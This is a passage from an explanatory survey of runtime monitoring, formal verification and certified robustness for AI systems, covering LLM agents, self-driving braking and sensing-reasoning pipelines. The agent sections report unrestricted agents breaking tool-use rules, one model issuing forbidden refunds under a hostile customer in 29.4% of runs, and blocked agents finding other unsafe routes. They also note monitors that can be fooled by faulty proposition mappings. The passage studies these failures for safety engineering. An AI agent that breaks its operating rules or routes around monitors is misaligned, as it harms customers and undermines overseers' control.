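Monitors can also check software in which the learned component chooses the actions. A *language-model agent* is a large language model that acts by calling tools, such as a program that looks up a customer's order. Each call has a name, arguments and a result, and the sequence of calls is a trace. "No data access before authentication" becomes

$$\neg access\ \mathbf{W}\ auth$$

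where $\mathbf{W}$, "weak until", works like "until" but also accepts a trace in which authentication never happens, provided there is no access either. If the first call fetches an order, the formula is violated at once, whatever follows.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that checks each call against temporal rules before the call runs. Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace and uses a logic solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, it discards the call and has the model generate another. When the model's internal probabilities are accessible, Agent-C rewinds the text to the start of the call. With commercial models, it must resend the whole prompt.

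They tested it on τ-bench, a customer service simulation in which a second language model plays the customer. The simulation has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In the table, "utility" is the share of tasks the agent completed without breaking a rule. The unrestricted agents received the same rules in written instructions.

| Model | Tasks | Kept the rules, unrestricted | Utility, unrestricted | Utility with Agent-C |
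|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

With Agent-C, every agent followed the rules in every run. Agent-C prevents any call that breaks a rule from running, so this result mainly confirms that the program works as intended. The increase in utility is also partly due to how utility is defined, because an unrestricted agent that completes a task but breaks a rule along the way scores zero. Kamath and colleagues do not report how often this happened. However, the unrestricted Qwen3-32B could have scored at most 37.7% on the retail tasks, and it scored 53.3% with Agent-C, so it must have properly completed some tasks in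 which it would otherwise have broken a rule.

The benefit of Agent-C is clearest when the customer is hostile. In 17 retail scenarios written to provoke a violation, the unrestricted Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden task in 29.4% of runs, for example by sending a refund to a different payment account. With Agent-C, it did so in none. Agent-C also slows the system down. With Qwen3-32B, it raised the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

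### What blocking does to the task

Elkoussy and Perez measured whether agents answered correctly separately from whether they followed the rules. Their agents follow written procedures with loops and branches, using tools that do simple arithmetic. The rules cover the order, number and arguments of the tool calls. The compliance score is 1 minus the weighted share of rules the agent broke during the run. Rules about order and number carry about 73% of the weight.

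One experiment ran seven models 360 times each in three settings. In the first, the monitor only scored the finished run. In "block-and-warn", it stopped a call that broke a rule and explained why, but let the call through if the model immediately repeated it. In "soft-block", it ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | Compliance, no blocking | Compliance, block-and-warn | Correct, no blocking | Correct, block-and-warn | Correct, soft-block |
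|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

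Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models. It raised the average share of correct answers by about two percentage points, but only because two models made large gains, and the other five gave fewer correct answers than before. Soft-block lowered the share of correct answers for all seven.

One possible reason is that many of the blocked calls would probably have led to a correct answer. Without blocking, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94.4% of answers right even though it often made its calls in the wrong order. Blocking is still worthwhile if the order matters for safety, as with authentication, but not if the rule merely describes one of several good procedures. Elkoussy and Perez say they have no general account of when enforcement helps.

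*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports an even worse result. In one study on τ-bench, blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correctly completed in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. Agent-C's utility on the same benchmark was far higher. This may be partly because Agent-C blocks every call that breaks an encoded rule and makes the model try again immediately, but the two studies differ too much to tell. Dantas and colleagues give the 5% finding their lowest grade of certainty because it rests on a single study.

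### Preventing a violation

To detect a violation, a monitor only needs to reach a correct verdict, even if it comes late. To prevent one, it must reach the verdict before the event takes effect, and there must be a harmless alternative. Tool calls suit this well because the customer's order doesn't change while a solver runs. A car keeps moving during the check, and once a monitor has found "always above 5 metres" violated, it is too late to prevent the violation. A braking system would therefore have to act on a prediction and have a manoeuvre ready that still works at that point.

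Blocking an action can also cause harm. If an agent has withdrawn money from one account to transfer it to another and the monitor blocks its next call, the money may never reach the second account. Elkoussy and Perez warn of such half-finished procedures and suggest responding to some violations by undoing earlier steps or asking a person.

Blocking a call also cannot make the agent take an action that a rule requires. Under the rule "after opening a file, close it", the agent may make only acceptable calls and then announce that it has finished while the file is still open. Agent-C checks for unmet obligations when the agent tries to end the run, and ends the run in an error state if any remain. Kamath and colleagues' proven guarantee for whole runs covers only runs that end normally. Their solver also looks for a logically possible continuation, which the agent may be unable to carry out,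 just as the car 8 metres from the obstacle could no longer stop in time.

Training can reduce violations before any monitor has to intervene. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward based half on the compliance score and half on correct answers and resemblance to a reference trace. Its compliance on the full benchmark rose from 0.562 to 0.775, and its correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2%. The temporal rules account for only part of these gains. Training gives a weaker guarantee than blocking calls, because a trained model can still break a rule.

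### From events to propositions

A monitor relies on another program to decide from raw events whether each proposition in the formula, such as "authenticated" or "obstacle", is true, so its verdict can only be as good as that decision. In Agent-C's retail rules, a customer counts as authenticated once a search for their email address has returned the user who owns the order. This follows the shop's written policy, but anyone who knows the address can be authenticated as that customer.

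Other rules require the customer's explicit approval. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool that records this approval in the trace. The agent calls the tool itself, so the proposition "the customer has confirmed" depends on how the language model interprets the conversation. If the model misreads a hesitant reply as a yes, the trace will show an approval, and the solver will correctly infer from the trace that the agent kept the rule.

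Another experiment by Elkoussy and Perez shows how much the choice of mapping matters. Agents answered questions about where functions are defined in a codebase. The rule required every file and function named in the answer to have appeared in something the agent had read. A program that extracted the names by matching text patterns found the rule satisfied in 20.9% of runs. A language model that judged whether the trace supported the answer accepted only 6.4%. The two agreed on 77.6% of runs, but mostly because both usually answered no. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.09. An answer of "I don't know" also satisfies the rule, since it names no files or functions.

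The weak point of perception formulas is their reliance on object identity. "The same object keeps its class" can be checked only if a tracker correctly identifies the same object over time, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume that it does. In their six KITTI pictures, the tracker sometimes failed to do this. In the fifth picture, the cyclist's earlier number is attached to a box almost identical to the pedestrian's box in the fourth. A monitor would report another change of class there, although the error was in the numbering.

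If a learned classifier supplies the proposition, even a low error rate can cause frequent false alarms when monitoring an "always" formula. Suppose the classifier processes ten pictures a second and wrongly reports "out of lane" in 1% of them, with independent errors. In 30 seconds of faultless driving, the monitor for "always in lane" raises a false alarm with probability $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. Hekmatnejad and colleagues mention a weaker requirement, that perception be right in at least four of every five pictures. Applied to separate groups of five, it would reduce the false-alarm probability to about 6%, but it helps much less if the errors come in runs.

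## What does a passed check leave open?

Suppose a company has run every kind of check on its braking system, each time against the formula "the distance is always above 5 metres". The table lists five possible results, with the strongest claim an engineer can base on each and the runs that claim covers.

| Result | What an engineer can claim | Runs covered |
|---|---|---|
| A falsifier found a counterexample | The simulated car can violate the property | The one run it found |
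| A falsifier found no counterexample | None of the runs it tried violated the property | The runs it tried |
| A verifier completed a proof | No run of the model violates the property | Every run the model permits, up to the proof's time limit if it has one |
| 300 random runs all passed | With 95% confidence, fewer than about 1% of runs violate the property | Runs drawn from the same distribution as the 300 |
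| A monitor reported no violation in a month of driving | The recorded signals satisfied the property | The recorded runs, up to the moment each recording stopped |

A counterexample shows that the system can fail in the simulator, but not that it will fail on the road. Of eight test-track runs that repeated failing simulations, three were safe.

Of the four passes, only the proof and the probability apply to runs that nobody has carried out. The proof covers those runs only if the model permits everything that can happen, and the probability only if future runs resemble the sample. Verifiers often make the proof's assumption explicit by including the environment in the claim, as *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains. If $M$ is the car alone and $E$ describes its surroundings, the claim $E, M\models\varphi$ means that the car satisfies the property $\varphi$ in surroundings that fit $E$.

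### When the formula misses the point

A formula that requires a car to keep 5 metres from a stationary obstacle covers only that distance. A car can satisfy it by never moving, or while swerving around the obstacle and hitting a cyclist. Engineers can add more formulas, but these soon conflict, for example when the only way to avoid the cyclist is to cross a solid line.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose requiring developers of safety-critical AI to supply quantitative guarantees. For self-driving cars, they suggest a *rulebook*, a set of rules that people still have to write and rank by priority. If avoiding people ranks above staying in lane, the car should cross the line when that is necessary to avoid someone.

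The gap between a formula and what its developer intended grows when the developer uses the formula as a training target. A controller trained to maximise the robustness value of "always above 5 metres" would stay as far as possible from everything, and might reverse away from a traffic jam. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require that a system be able to satisfy a safety specification completely, so that it gains nothing by going further. Capping the robustness value at 2 metres would achieve this, though the capped formula would still leave out the cyclist.

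### Passing because the condition never occurred

Take the rule "whenever the obstacle is less than 20 metres away, the brakes reach at least half pressure within 2 seconds". With distance $d$ and brake pressure $b$ between 0 and 1, it is

$$\mathbf{G}\big(d<20\ \rightarrow\ \mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\,(b\ge 0.5)\big)$$

A run that never tests a rule can get a much higher robustness value than one that does. "If $p$ then $q$" means "not $p$, or $q$", so its robustness value is the larger of the values for "not $p$" and $q$. For a rule that the car must brake when an obstacle is within 20 metres, the value is at least 40 on an empty motorway where the nearest obstacle is never closer than 60 metres. The value is at most 0.5 when the car does come within 20 metres of an obstacle and brakes as hard as it can.

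A conditional rule passes *vacuously* when its condition is never met. If the condition is that an obstacle is close, a falsifier is partly protected against this, because it lowers the robustness value by bringing the obstacle closer, but a monitor is not. The problem is worse if the condition is "the network reports an obstacle", because a network that never reports one satisfies the rule in every run.

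A simple test for a vacuous pass is to replace the specification's conclusion with something impossible and repeat the check. If "whenever the obstacle is less than 20 metres away, 1 equals 2" also passes, the obstacle never came that close. The problem is familiar from circuit design. Seshia and colleagues cite a 2001 paper about detecting vacuous passes when they discuss the difficulty of writing good specifications.

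An entire proof can be vacuous as well. Suppose one engineer adds the assumption that visibility is always above 100 metres and another adds fog that cuts it to 50. No run meets both, so the model has no runs, and a verifier can prove anything about it, including that the car is always both moving and parked. Finding one run that meets all the assumptions rules this out.

### Causes that the model leaves out

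Suppose a verifier proves that a car travelling at 20 metres per second stops in time if it starts braking 35 metres from an obstacle. In the model, the car slows at 8 metres per second squared, so it stops within 25 metres. On a wet road, it might slow at only 4 metres per second squared and would need 50 metres. The proof is correct for the model, but it doesn't cover this case because the model doesn't include wet roads.

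Seshia and colleagues write that for a car in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter. In traditional verification, engineers usually model unknown surroundings by allowing any behaviour that meets certain constraints, even if some of it could never occur. Doing this for a car would probably produce so many spurious violations that the check would be useless.

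They suggest looking for assumptions about the environment that are sufficient for the property and that the car can monitor as it drives. In the example, keeping 5 metres from the obstacle requires a deceleration of more than 6.7 metres per second squared. That is the weakest sufficient assumption, but a car cannot easily measure the road's grip before it brakes. A designer might have to settle for a stricter assumption that sensors can check, such as "no rain today and the temperature is above 5 degrees". The car would then lose its guarantee on many safe roads, and it would still not detect spilled oil.

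The environment can also change in response to the car. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a safety record may stop being valid if human drivers get used to self-driving cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them. They also write that a million miles without a test driver's intervention suggests a failure rate of probably less than one in a million miles. This is a little optimistic, because a car with exactly that failure rate would still have a 37% chance of a clean record over that distance. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is lower would take about 3 million miles without an intervention.

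### After the time limit, and after an update

A proof with a limit of 20 seconds is compatible with a crash in the 21st. Longer proofs have a different weakness, which is that the model has more time to go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a property proved for $n$ steps holds in the real world with probability at least

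$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

With $\epsilon=0.001$ and ten steps a second, this gives 90% after ten seconds, 55% after a minute and 0.2% after ten minutes. The formula holds only if $\epsilon$ bounds the error at each step whatever happened before. If $\epsilon$ is only an average rate, the figure for one minute drops to $1-600\times 0.001$, or 40%. These are all lower bounds, since an error in the model need not lead to a crash.

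Proofs that cover only a short time can still be enough if the car always has a safe fallback. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the proposal, describes a *simplex* design, which pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple backup. The verifier only has to show that the backup could still take over after the next step or two.

For example, a car at 10 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 6.25 metres to stop. To keep more than 5 metres from the obstacle, it has to start braking more than 11.25 metres away. At 12.5 metres, the unverified controller may continue for another tenth of a second, which brings the car to 11.5 metres. Another tenth of a second would bring it to 10.5 metres, so the backup takes over at 11.5 metres and stops the car 5.25 metres from the obstacle. Repeating this short check keeps the car safe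 indefinitely, provided the brakes work as modelled and the distance used in the check is correct.

Retraining the network invalidates much of the evidence, because the error rates and any proof that analysed the weights describe the old network. Old counterexamples remain useful as tests, but passing them proves little about other scenes. In the Boeing taxiing study, extra training on pictures of the runway crossing lowered the success rate from 82% to 73%.

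Part of a proof based on a perception contract still holds after the network is updated. That part shows that the controller tolerates every error the contract permits, and it doesn't refer to the network. The engineer only has to show that the new network meets the same contract. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend organising the evidence this way so that developers don't have to certify everything again when they introduce a new component. Seshia and colleagues point out that if the network keeps learning while the car drives, verification must either account for its future changes in advance or continue as it changes.

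### The dispute over provable guarantees

Researchers disagree about how far careful engineering can close these gaps. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that existing work does not achieve provable guarantees. They write that verifiers that bound a network's output could handle about 10,000 neurons, while networks in practical use have millions. They add that test-coverage measures borrowed from ordinary software correlate only weakly with a network's defects. They consider it infeasible in practice to guarantee that failures never happen, because the environment is too uncertain.

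They propose a method with two steps, one for the whole system and one for its learned components. Engineers first analyse and test the system, then examine the components in detail and work out how statistical guarantees about them carry over to the system. For a temporal-logic property $\varphi$, the result would have the form

$$P\big(err(\varphi)\le\epsilon\big)>1-\delta$$

This means that, with confidence above $1-\delta$, the estimate of whether the system satisfies $\varphi$ is wrong by at most $\epsilon$.

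The component's guarantee comes from a monitor that compares each new input with past ones. It groups recorded inputs by similarity, using features the network has learned, and draws a box around each group. The monitor accepts a new decision if it falls in a box of good decisions and rejects it if it falls in a box of bad ones.

The number of recorded cases in a box determines how tightly its error rate can be bounded. If a box drawn in advance holds 1,000 independent cases without an error, Hoeffding's inequality bounds its error rate at 5.9% with 99.9% confidence. An exact calculation for zero errors gives 0.7%, which is still high for a camera that takes ten pictures a second. A separate estimate covers how reliably the monitor can tell whether future inputs fall inside its boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two estimates to future work, so they have outlined how to get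 a guarantee but do not yet have one. Their approach also requires future inputs to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

Bensalem and colleagues are right that nobody has a guarantee if the word means a theorem about a car on a road, but theorems about models of complete loops do exist. Akinwande and colleagues, for example, decided every cell of the grey braking benchmark. Their proof covers a car whose images come from a generator, and nobody has bounded the difference between those images and a real camera's.

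Seshia and colleagues are more hopeful. They define *Verified AI* as the goal of building AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances of meeting mathematically specified requirements, and they propose a research programme for each obstacle to that goal. But they expect it will be difficult, if not impossible, to build a self-driving car that is correct by design, and they recommend adding checks and backups that operate while the car is driving.

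For Dalrymple and colleagues, a guarantee needs a *world model* that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the specification relative to the model. They argue that testing alone cannot be enough, since testers may miss a failure that an adversary later finds. They also cite bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut failures to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the use of models, but a low failure rate is weaker than a proof that a bridge will stand.

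They also rank each part of a guarantee by how much safety it would provide. Their scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10. An automated search that adapts its tests to the system's responses is at level 4, and a sound bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero, is at level 9. Their scale for world models runs from 0 to 5, with a trained black-box simulator at level 1. By these standards, the braking benchmark combines a level-9 proof with images from a level-1 world model.

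Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can model the physical world well enough. On this view, any proof will cover only a rough approximation of the world and will hold for a short time at best. Dickson's example is the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers verified that its onboard software had no internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself and could not rule out a faulty transistor. A physical model also needs detailed data about the starting state of the process, Dickson notes.

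The best answer to this, from the essay defending the proposal, is that a model can be true without being exact. A model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees may be right even though it can't predict the temperature. A starting state can likewise be a range instead of a measurement. Verification researchers call such a model a *sound over-approximation*, because it includes every behaviour that can happen and some that can't. For the car on the wet road, the model could allow any deceleration from 4 to 9 metres per second squared.

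To achieve this safety, a car travelling at 20 metres per second would have to start braking 55 metres from the obstacle, even on a dry road, where 30 metres is enough. In a town, the model would have to include pedestrians who may step off the kerb at any moment, and a car that allowed for this everywhere would hardly move. The disagreement is therefore about whether a model can cover everything that might really happen and still be used to prove something useful. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the claim that this is feasible "risible".

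Neither side has much evidence for systems with cameras. The essay cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained in a simulation that models the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but it has no certified error bound, so it is better evidence that simple models are useful than that they are sound. The essay also concedes that the approach suits well-understood domains such as power grids better than problems that depend on what individual people do. By that standard, driving on a city street is a hard case, although the essay and Dalrymple and colleagues both name self-driving cars as an application.

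Part of the dispute is a misunderstanding. Dickson says the proposal's supporters believe that a zero failure rate can be proved, and that rough estimates would be a more reasonable aim. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that the approach does not depend on a zero rate, because the specification can include a probability of harm. A difference remains, because a rough estimate, unlike a sound upper bound, can be too low.

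Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort on analysing the threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, since other people can then criticise them and a monitor can check some of them, but it is not evidence that the assumptions are true.

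A conditional guarantee still needs monitoring, although the commenter also argues that monitoring would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. For example, if a proof shows that the car is safe when the road has enough grip, a monitor still needs to check the grip.

### Dividing the work around a foundation model

Direct proof is even harder for the newest systems because they contain *foundation models*, which are large general-purpose models such as those that interpret both pictures and text. Zheng and colleagues argue that developers should not have to prove such a model correct before using it. They propose limiting what the model can do and proving properties of the parts around it.

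In a braking car built this way, the foundation model would turn camera pictures into an explicit list of objects with positions, speeds and uncertainties. It would have to report "unknown" when it could not tell. A planner would work from this list, and the three kinds of assurance would each have a separate task:

- Proof covers the parts with a precise definition of correctness, such as the planner, the contracts between components and the backup controller. It also supplies the conditions that a monitor should check.
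- Testing looks for situations in which the whole car fails and measures how warning signs behave beforehand. It might find, for example, how uncertain the distance estimate can become before braking is too late.
- Run-time protection uses a simplex design. A monitor applies the proved conditions and the measured thresholds, and either blocks a command or hands control to the backup.

Zheng and colleagues argue that proofs, test results and field data should be kept separate rather than merged into one confidence score. A threshold found by testing remains an empirical finding even when a proved monitor uses it. They also warn that monitors cannot check every proved property, because some depend on hidden states or future events.

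Foundation models can help with the checking too, as long as something else checks their output. In the TARGET system, a language model translates written traffic rules into a small formal language. Ordinary software then validates each translation and builds a driving test from it. Validation can catch a malformed rule, but a well-formed translation may still leave out an exception in the original, so Zheng and colleagues want human review as well.

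Their paper sets out an agenda and does not test a complete system. One of the four challenges they name is ensuring that representations such as the list of objects match the physical world. If the foundation model leaves a pedestrian off the list, the planner will not account for that pedestrian, even if its reasoning is flawless. A monitor that reads the same list will find nothing wrong, so the backup will not take over. A radar that detects the pedestrian independently could reveal the omission, but Zheng and colleagues list consistency between sensors among the problems that still lack a theory.

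## How does robustness certification with domain knowledge work?

When several classifiers process the same scene, rules about how their outputs should fit together can reveal errors. A stop sign is an octagon, so if one network reports a stop sign and another reports no octagon, at least one of them is wrong. A line of research separate from temporal logic uses such rules, called *domain knowledge*, to strengthen the guarantee that a single prediction stays correct under every small change to the input. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave what was, to their knowledge, the first such guarantee for a *sensing-reasoning pipeline*, in which several learned classifiers (the sensors) pass their outputs to a probabilistic model that encodes the rules and produces the final answer.

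### The size of an input change

A classifier is certifiably robust at an input $x$ with radius $r$ if it provably gives the same answer for every input closer to $x$ than $r$. For pictures, the usual distance is the $\ell_2$ norm, which squares the change in each colour value, adds the squares and takes the root:

$$\|\eta\|_2=\sqrt{\eta_1^2+\eta_2^2+\dots+\eta_n^2}$$

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. A change of size 0.25 could alter one value by 0.25 or all of them by about 0.0045, which is roughly one step on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file. Moving the whole picture sideways by one pixel usually makes a much larger change. A certificate of this size therefore covers faint noise and tampering, but not a change in camera angle.

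Researchers want proofs of robustness because attackers have repeatedly broken defences that had only passed tests. They usually report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs for which the system is proven to give the correct answer under any change to the input up to a given size.

### Randomized smoothing

Yang and colleagues get bounds for each sensor by using *randomized smoothing*, in a form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. The method treats the network as a black box, so it also works for large networks. The program makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to every colour value in each copy, runs the network on each copy and averages the outputs. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$.

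An attacker who changes the picture by at most $C$ shifts this cloud of noisy copies by at most $C$. If $C$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the average cannot have changed much. If the smoothed probability was $p$, then after the attack it lies between

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{C}{\sigma}\Big)\quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{C}{\sigma}\Big)$$

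Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. With $C=\sigma=0.25$, a smoothed probability of 0.9 stays between 0.61 and 0.99, so the answer is still "yes". A probability of 0.8 could fall to 0.44. When $C$ equals $\sigma$, a "yes" needs a smoothed probability above 0.84.

The true average is unknown, so the program estimates it from a finite number of noisy copies. If 10,000 copies all get the same answer, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the smoothed probability is above 0.9993. This limits the certified radius to about $3.2\,\sigma$. More noise raises the limit but makes the pictures harder to classify.

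### Rules with weights

The reasoning step in the pipeline is a *Markov logic network*, a probabilistic model built from logical rules with weights. It considers every possible *world*, meaning every way of making the sensors' statements true or false, and gives each world a probability:

$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_n)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\sum_i x_i\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}+\sum_k w_k f_k(x_1,\dots,x_n)\Big)$$

The variable $x_i$ is 1 if statement $i$ is true in that world, and $p_i$ is the probability that sensor $i$ assigns to the statement. Each $f_k$ is 1 in the worlds that fit pattern $k$ and 0 elsewhere, and $w_k$ is that pattern's weight. With no rules, the network returns the sensors' probabilities.

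Suppose a picture contains no animal, but an attacker has raised the "cat" sensor's output to 0.6 while the "animal" sensor's output stays at 0.1. The only rule gives "cat but not animal" a weight of −3, which multiplies the probability of that combination by $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The last column shows what happens if the attacker also raises the "animal" output to 0.9.

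| World | "Animal" at 0.1 | "Animal" at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| Animal but not cat | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
| Cat but not animal | 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.027 | 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.003 |
| Cat and animal | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| Probability of "cat" | 0.087 / 0.487 = 0.18 | 0.543 / 0.943 = 0.58 |

The rule defeats the first attack but not the second, in which the attacker has made both sensors tell the same false story. (In the illustration by Yang and colleagues, a world earns a positive weight of 5.3 for obeying "every cat is an animal". Rewarding obedience and penalising violations by the same amount give identical probabilities.)

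This rule can only lower the probability of "cat". If a picture shows a cat and the sensors return 0.9 for "cat" and 0.95 for "animal", an attacker who lowers "animal" to 0.05 reduces the final probability of "cat" to 0.47. Without the rule, the answer would have been correct, because the cat sensor was right and the attacker didn't change its output, so each extra sensor also gives an attacker another target.

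Raising a prediction's probability requires a rule in which another prediction implies it. In another example from the paper, the stop-sign sensor's certified range is 0.3 to 1.0, which is too wide to certify anything. A second sensor detects the word "STOP" with a probability of at least 0.9, and a rule states that the word implies the sign. Adding this sensor and rule, together with an octagon sensor, raises the lower end of the range to 0.7.

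Finite weights allow exceptions to rules. For example, snow can hide the corners of a real stop sign. If the rule that stop signs are octagonal has a moderate weight, strong evidence from other sensors can outweigh the failure to detect an octagon.

### From sensor bounds to a bound on the answer

The certificate for the pipeline has two parts. Smoothing shows how far each sensor's output can move when the picture changes by at most $C$. A second calculation finds the lowest and highest final answers the network can give for any combination of sensor outputs within those ranges.

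A picture without a cat might have smoothed outputs of 0.25 for "cat" and 0.05 for "animal", again with $C=\sigma$. Smoothing gives upper bounds of 0.63 for the first and 0.26 for the second. The cat sensor alone is not enough to certify "not a cat", because 0.63 is above one half. In this small network, the final probability of "cat" rises with both sensors, so it is highest, at 0.33, when both are at their upper bounds. This is below one half, so the pipeline certifies "not a cat".

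Both steps are conservative. The second assumes the attacker can push every sensor to its worst value at once, although all the sensors process the same image and the change that most affects one may hardly affect another. Interval arithmetic lost the connection between speed and braking in the same way. The sampled bounds must also hold for all sensors together, so for the whole certificate to hold with 99.9% confidence, each of 25 sensors needs a bound that holds with about 99.996% confidence.

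### Why exact checking is hard

Computing the final answer means adding up the weights of all worlds, and the number of worlds doubles with every statement. A computer can add the weights one by one for 25 statements (about 34 million worlds), but not for 163 (about $10^{49}$).

Yang and colleagues prove that checking robustness is *#P-hard* for Markov logic networks in general. The class #P contains counting problems, such as counting the variable settings that satisfy a formula. Counting solutions is at least as hard as finding one, and nobody knows an efficient way to do either in general.

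Their proof shows that a fast robustness checker would also be a fast counter. Let $Z_1$ be the total weight of the worlds in which the answer is "yes" and $Z_0$ the total weight of the others, so the probability of "yes" is $Z_1/(Z_0+Z_1)$. Now multiply the weight of every "yes" world by $e^\beta$:

$$\Pr(\text{yes})=\frac{e^{\beta}Z_1}{Z_0+e^{\beta}Z_1}$$

As $\beta$ grows, this probability rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve that is steepest where the probability is one half. A robustness checker can check whether a small change in $\beta$ moves the probability by less than a given amount. Running it with different amounts measures the curve's steepness at one point, and repeating this for different values of $\beta$ finds the steepest point. There $e^\beta = Z_0/Z_1$, so the original probability is $1/(1+e^\beta)$. For the cat, the steepest point is at $\beta\approx 1.53$, which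 gives the original probability of 0.18.

This describes the worst case. Small networks remain easy to check, as do larger ones whose rules form a simple tree.

### The Lagrangian bound

The certification algorithm assumes that another program can compute the sums over worlds exactly. Finding the worst case is still difficult because the sensor outputs can take any values within their ranges, and each output affects both the fraction's numerator and its denominator.

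A crude solution is to treat the top and the bottom separately, dividing the largest possible weight of the "yes" worlds by the smallest possible weight $Z_2$ of all worlds. This gives a valid upper bound, but it pretends that a sensor can be high in one half of the fraction and low in the other. *Lagrange multipliers*, written $\lambda_i$, put a price on that disagreement. Let $s_i$ be the change in sensor $i$, measured in log-odds, the quantity $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ in the network's formula. Then, for any choice of multipliers,

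$$\max_{s}\ \ln\frac{Z_1(s)}{Z_2(s)}\ \le\ \max_{s}\Big[\ln Z_1(s)+\sum_i\lambda_i s_i\Big]-\min_{s'}\Big[\ln Z_2(s')+\sum_i\lambda_i s'_i\Big]$$

When $s$ and $s'$ are the same, the two penalties cancel and the right side equals the true logarithm. Letting them differ can only make the right side larger, so every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound. A poor choice loosens the bound but never produces a false certificate.

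Raising one sensor's log-odds by 1 raises $\ln Z_1$ and $\ln Z_2$ by something between 0 and 1. With a multiplier of 0 or more, both brackets therefore rise with that sensor's output, and with a multiplier of −1 or less neither does. Either way, the extremes lie at the ends of the sensor's range, so the program only has to evaluate the sums there. (The conference paper writes the penalty in changes of probability, for which −1 is not low enough. The argument works in log-odds.)

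Yang and colleagues search only these two ranges of multipliers, by grid or at random, and report that the results were reasonable. Skipping the range between −1 and 0 can loosen the bound. In the example with the certified "not a cat", the true worst case is 0.33. The crude bound, with both multipliers at 0, is 0.67, and the best bound that the two ranges allow is 0.62, which is too high to certify anything. With −1 for the cat sensor and −0.45 for the animal sensor, the bound drops to 0.33. Two sensors can be handled without this method, but in larger networks the same looseness could cause it to miss valid certificates. The paper also proves a convexity property that would help a program search the skipped range.

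### Road signs and stock news

The road-sign experiment uses 12 types of German sign. Its pipeline has 25 sensors, 12 for the signs and 13 for attributes such as an octagonal border. Some rules link a sign to its attributes, and others make pairs of shapes or colours mutually exclusive. The experiment compares this pipeline with a single smoothed classifier. For each size of change, the table gives each method's certified accuracy at its best noise level.

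| Size of change | Single smoothed model | Pipeline with rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 90.8% | 96.0% |
| 0.25 | 88.4% | 91.0% |
| 0.50 | 73.2% | 75.5% |
| 1.00 | 61.7% | 62.5% |

The advantage shrinks from five percentage points to less than one as the change grows. Certifying one picture takes 5.39 seconds.

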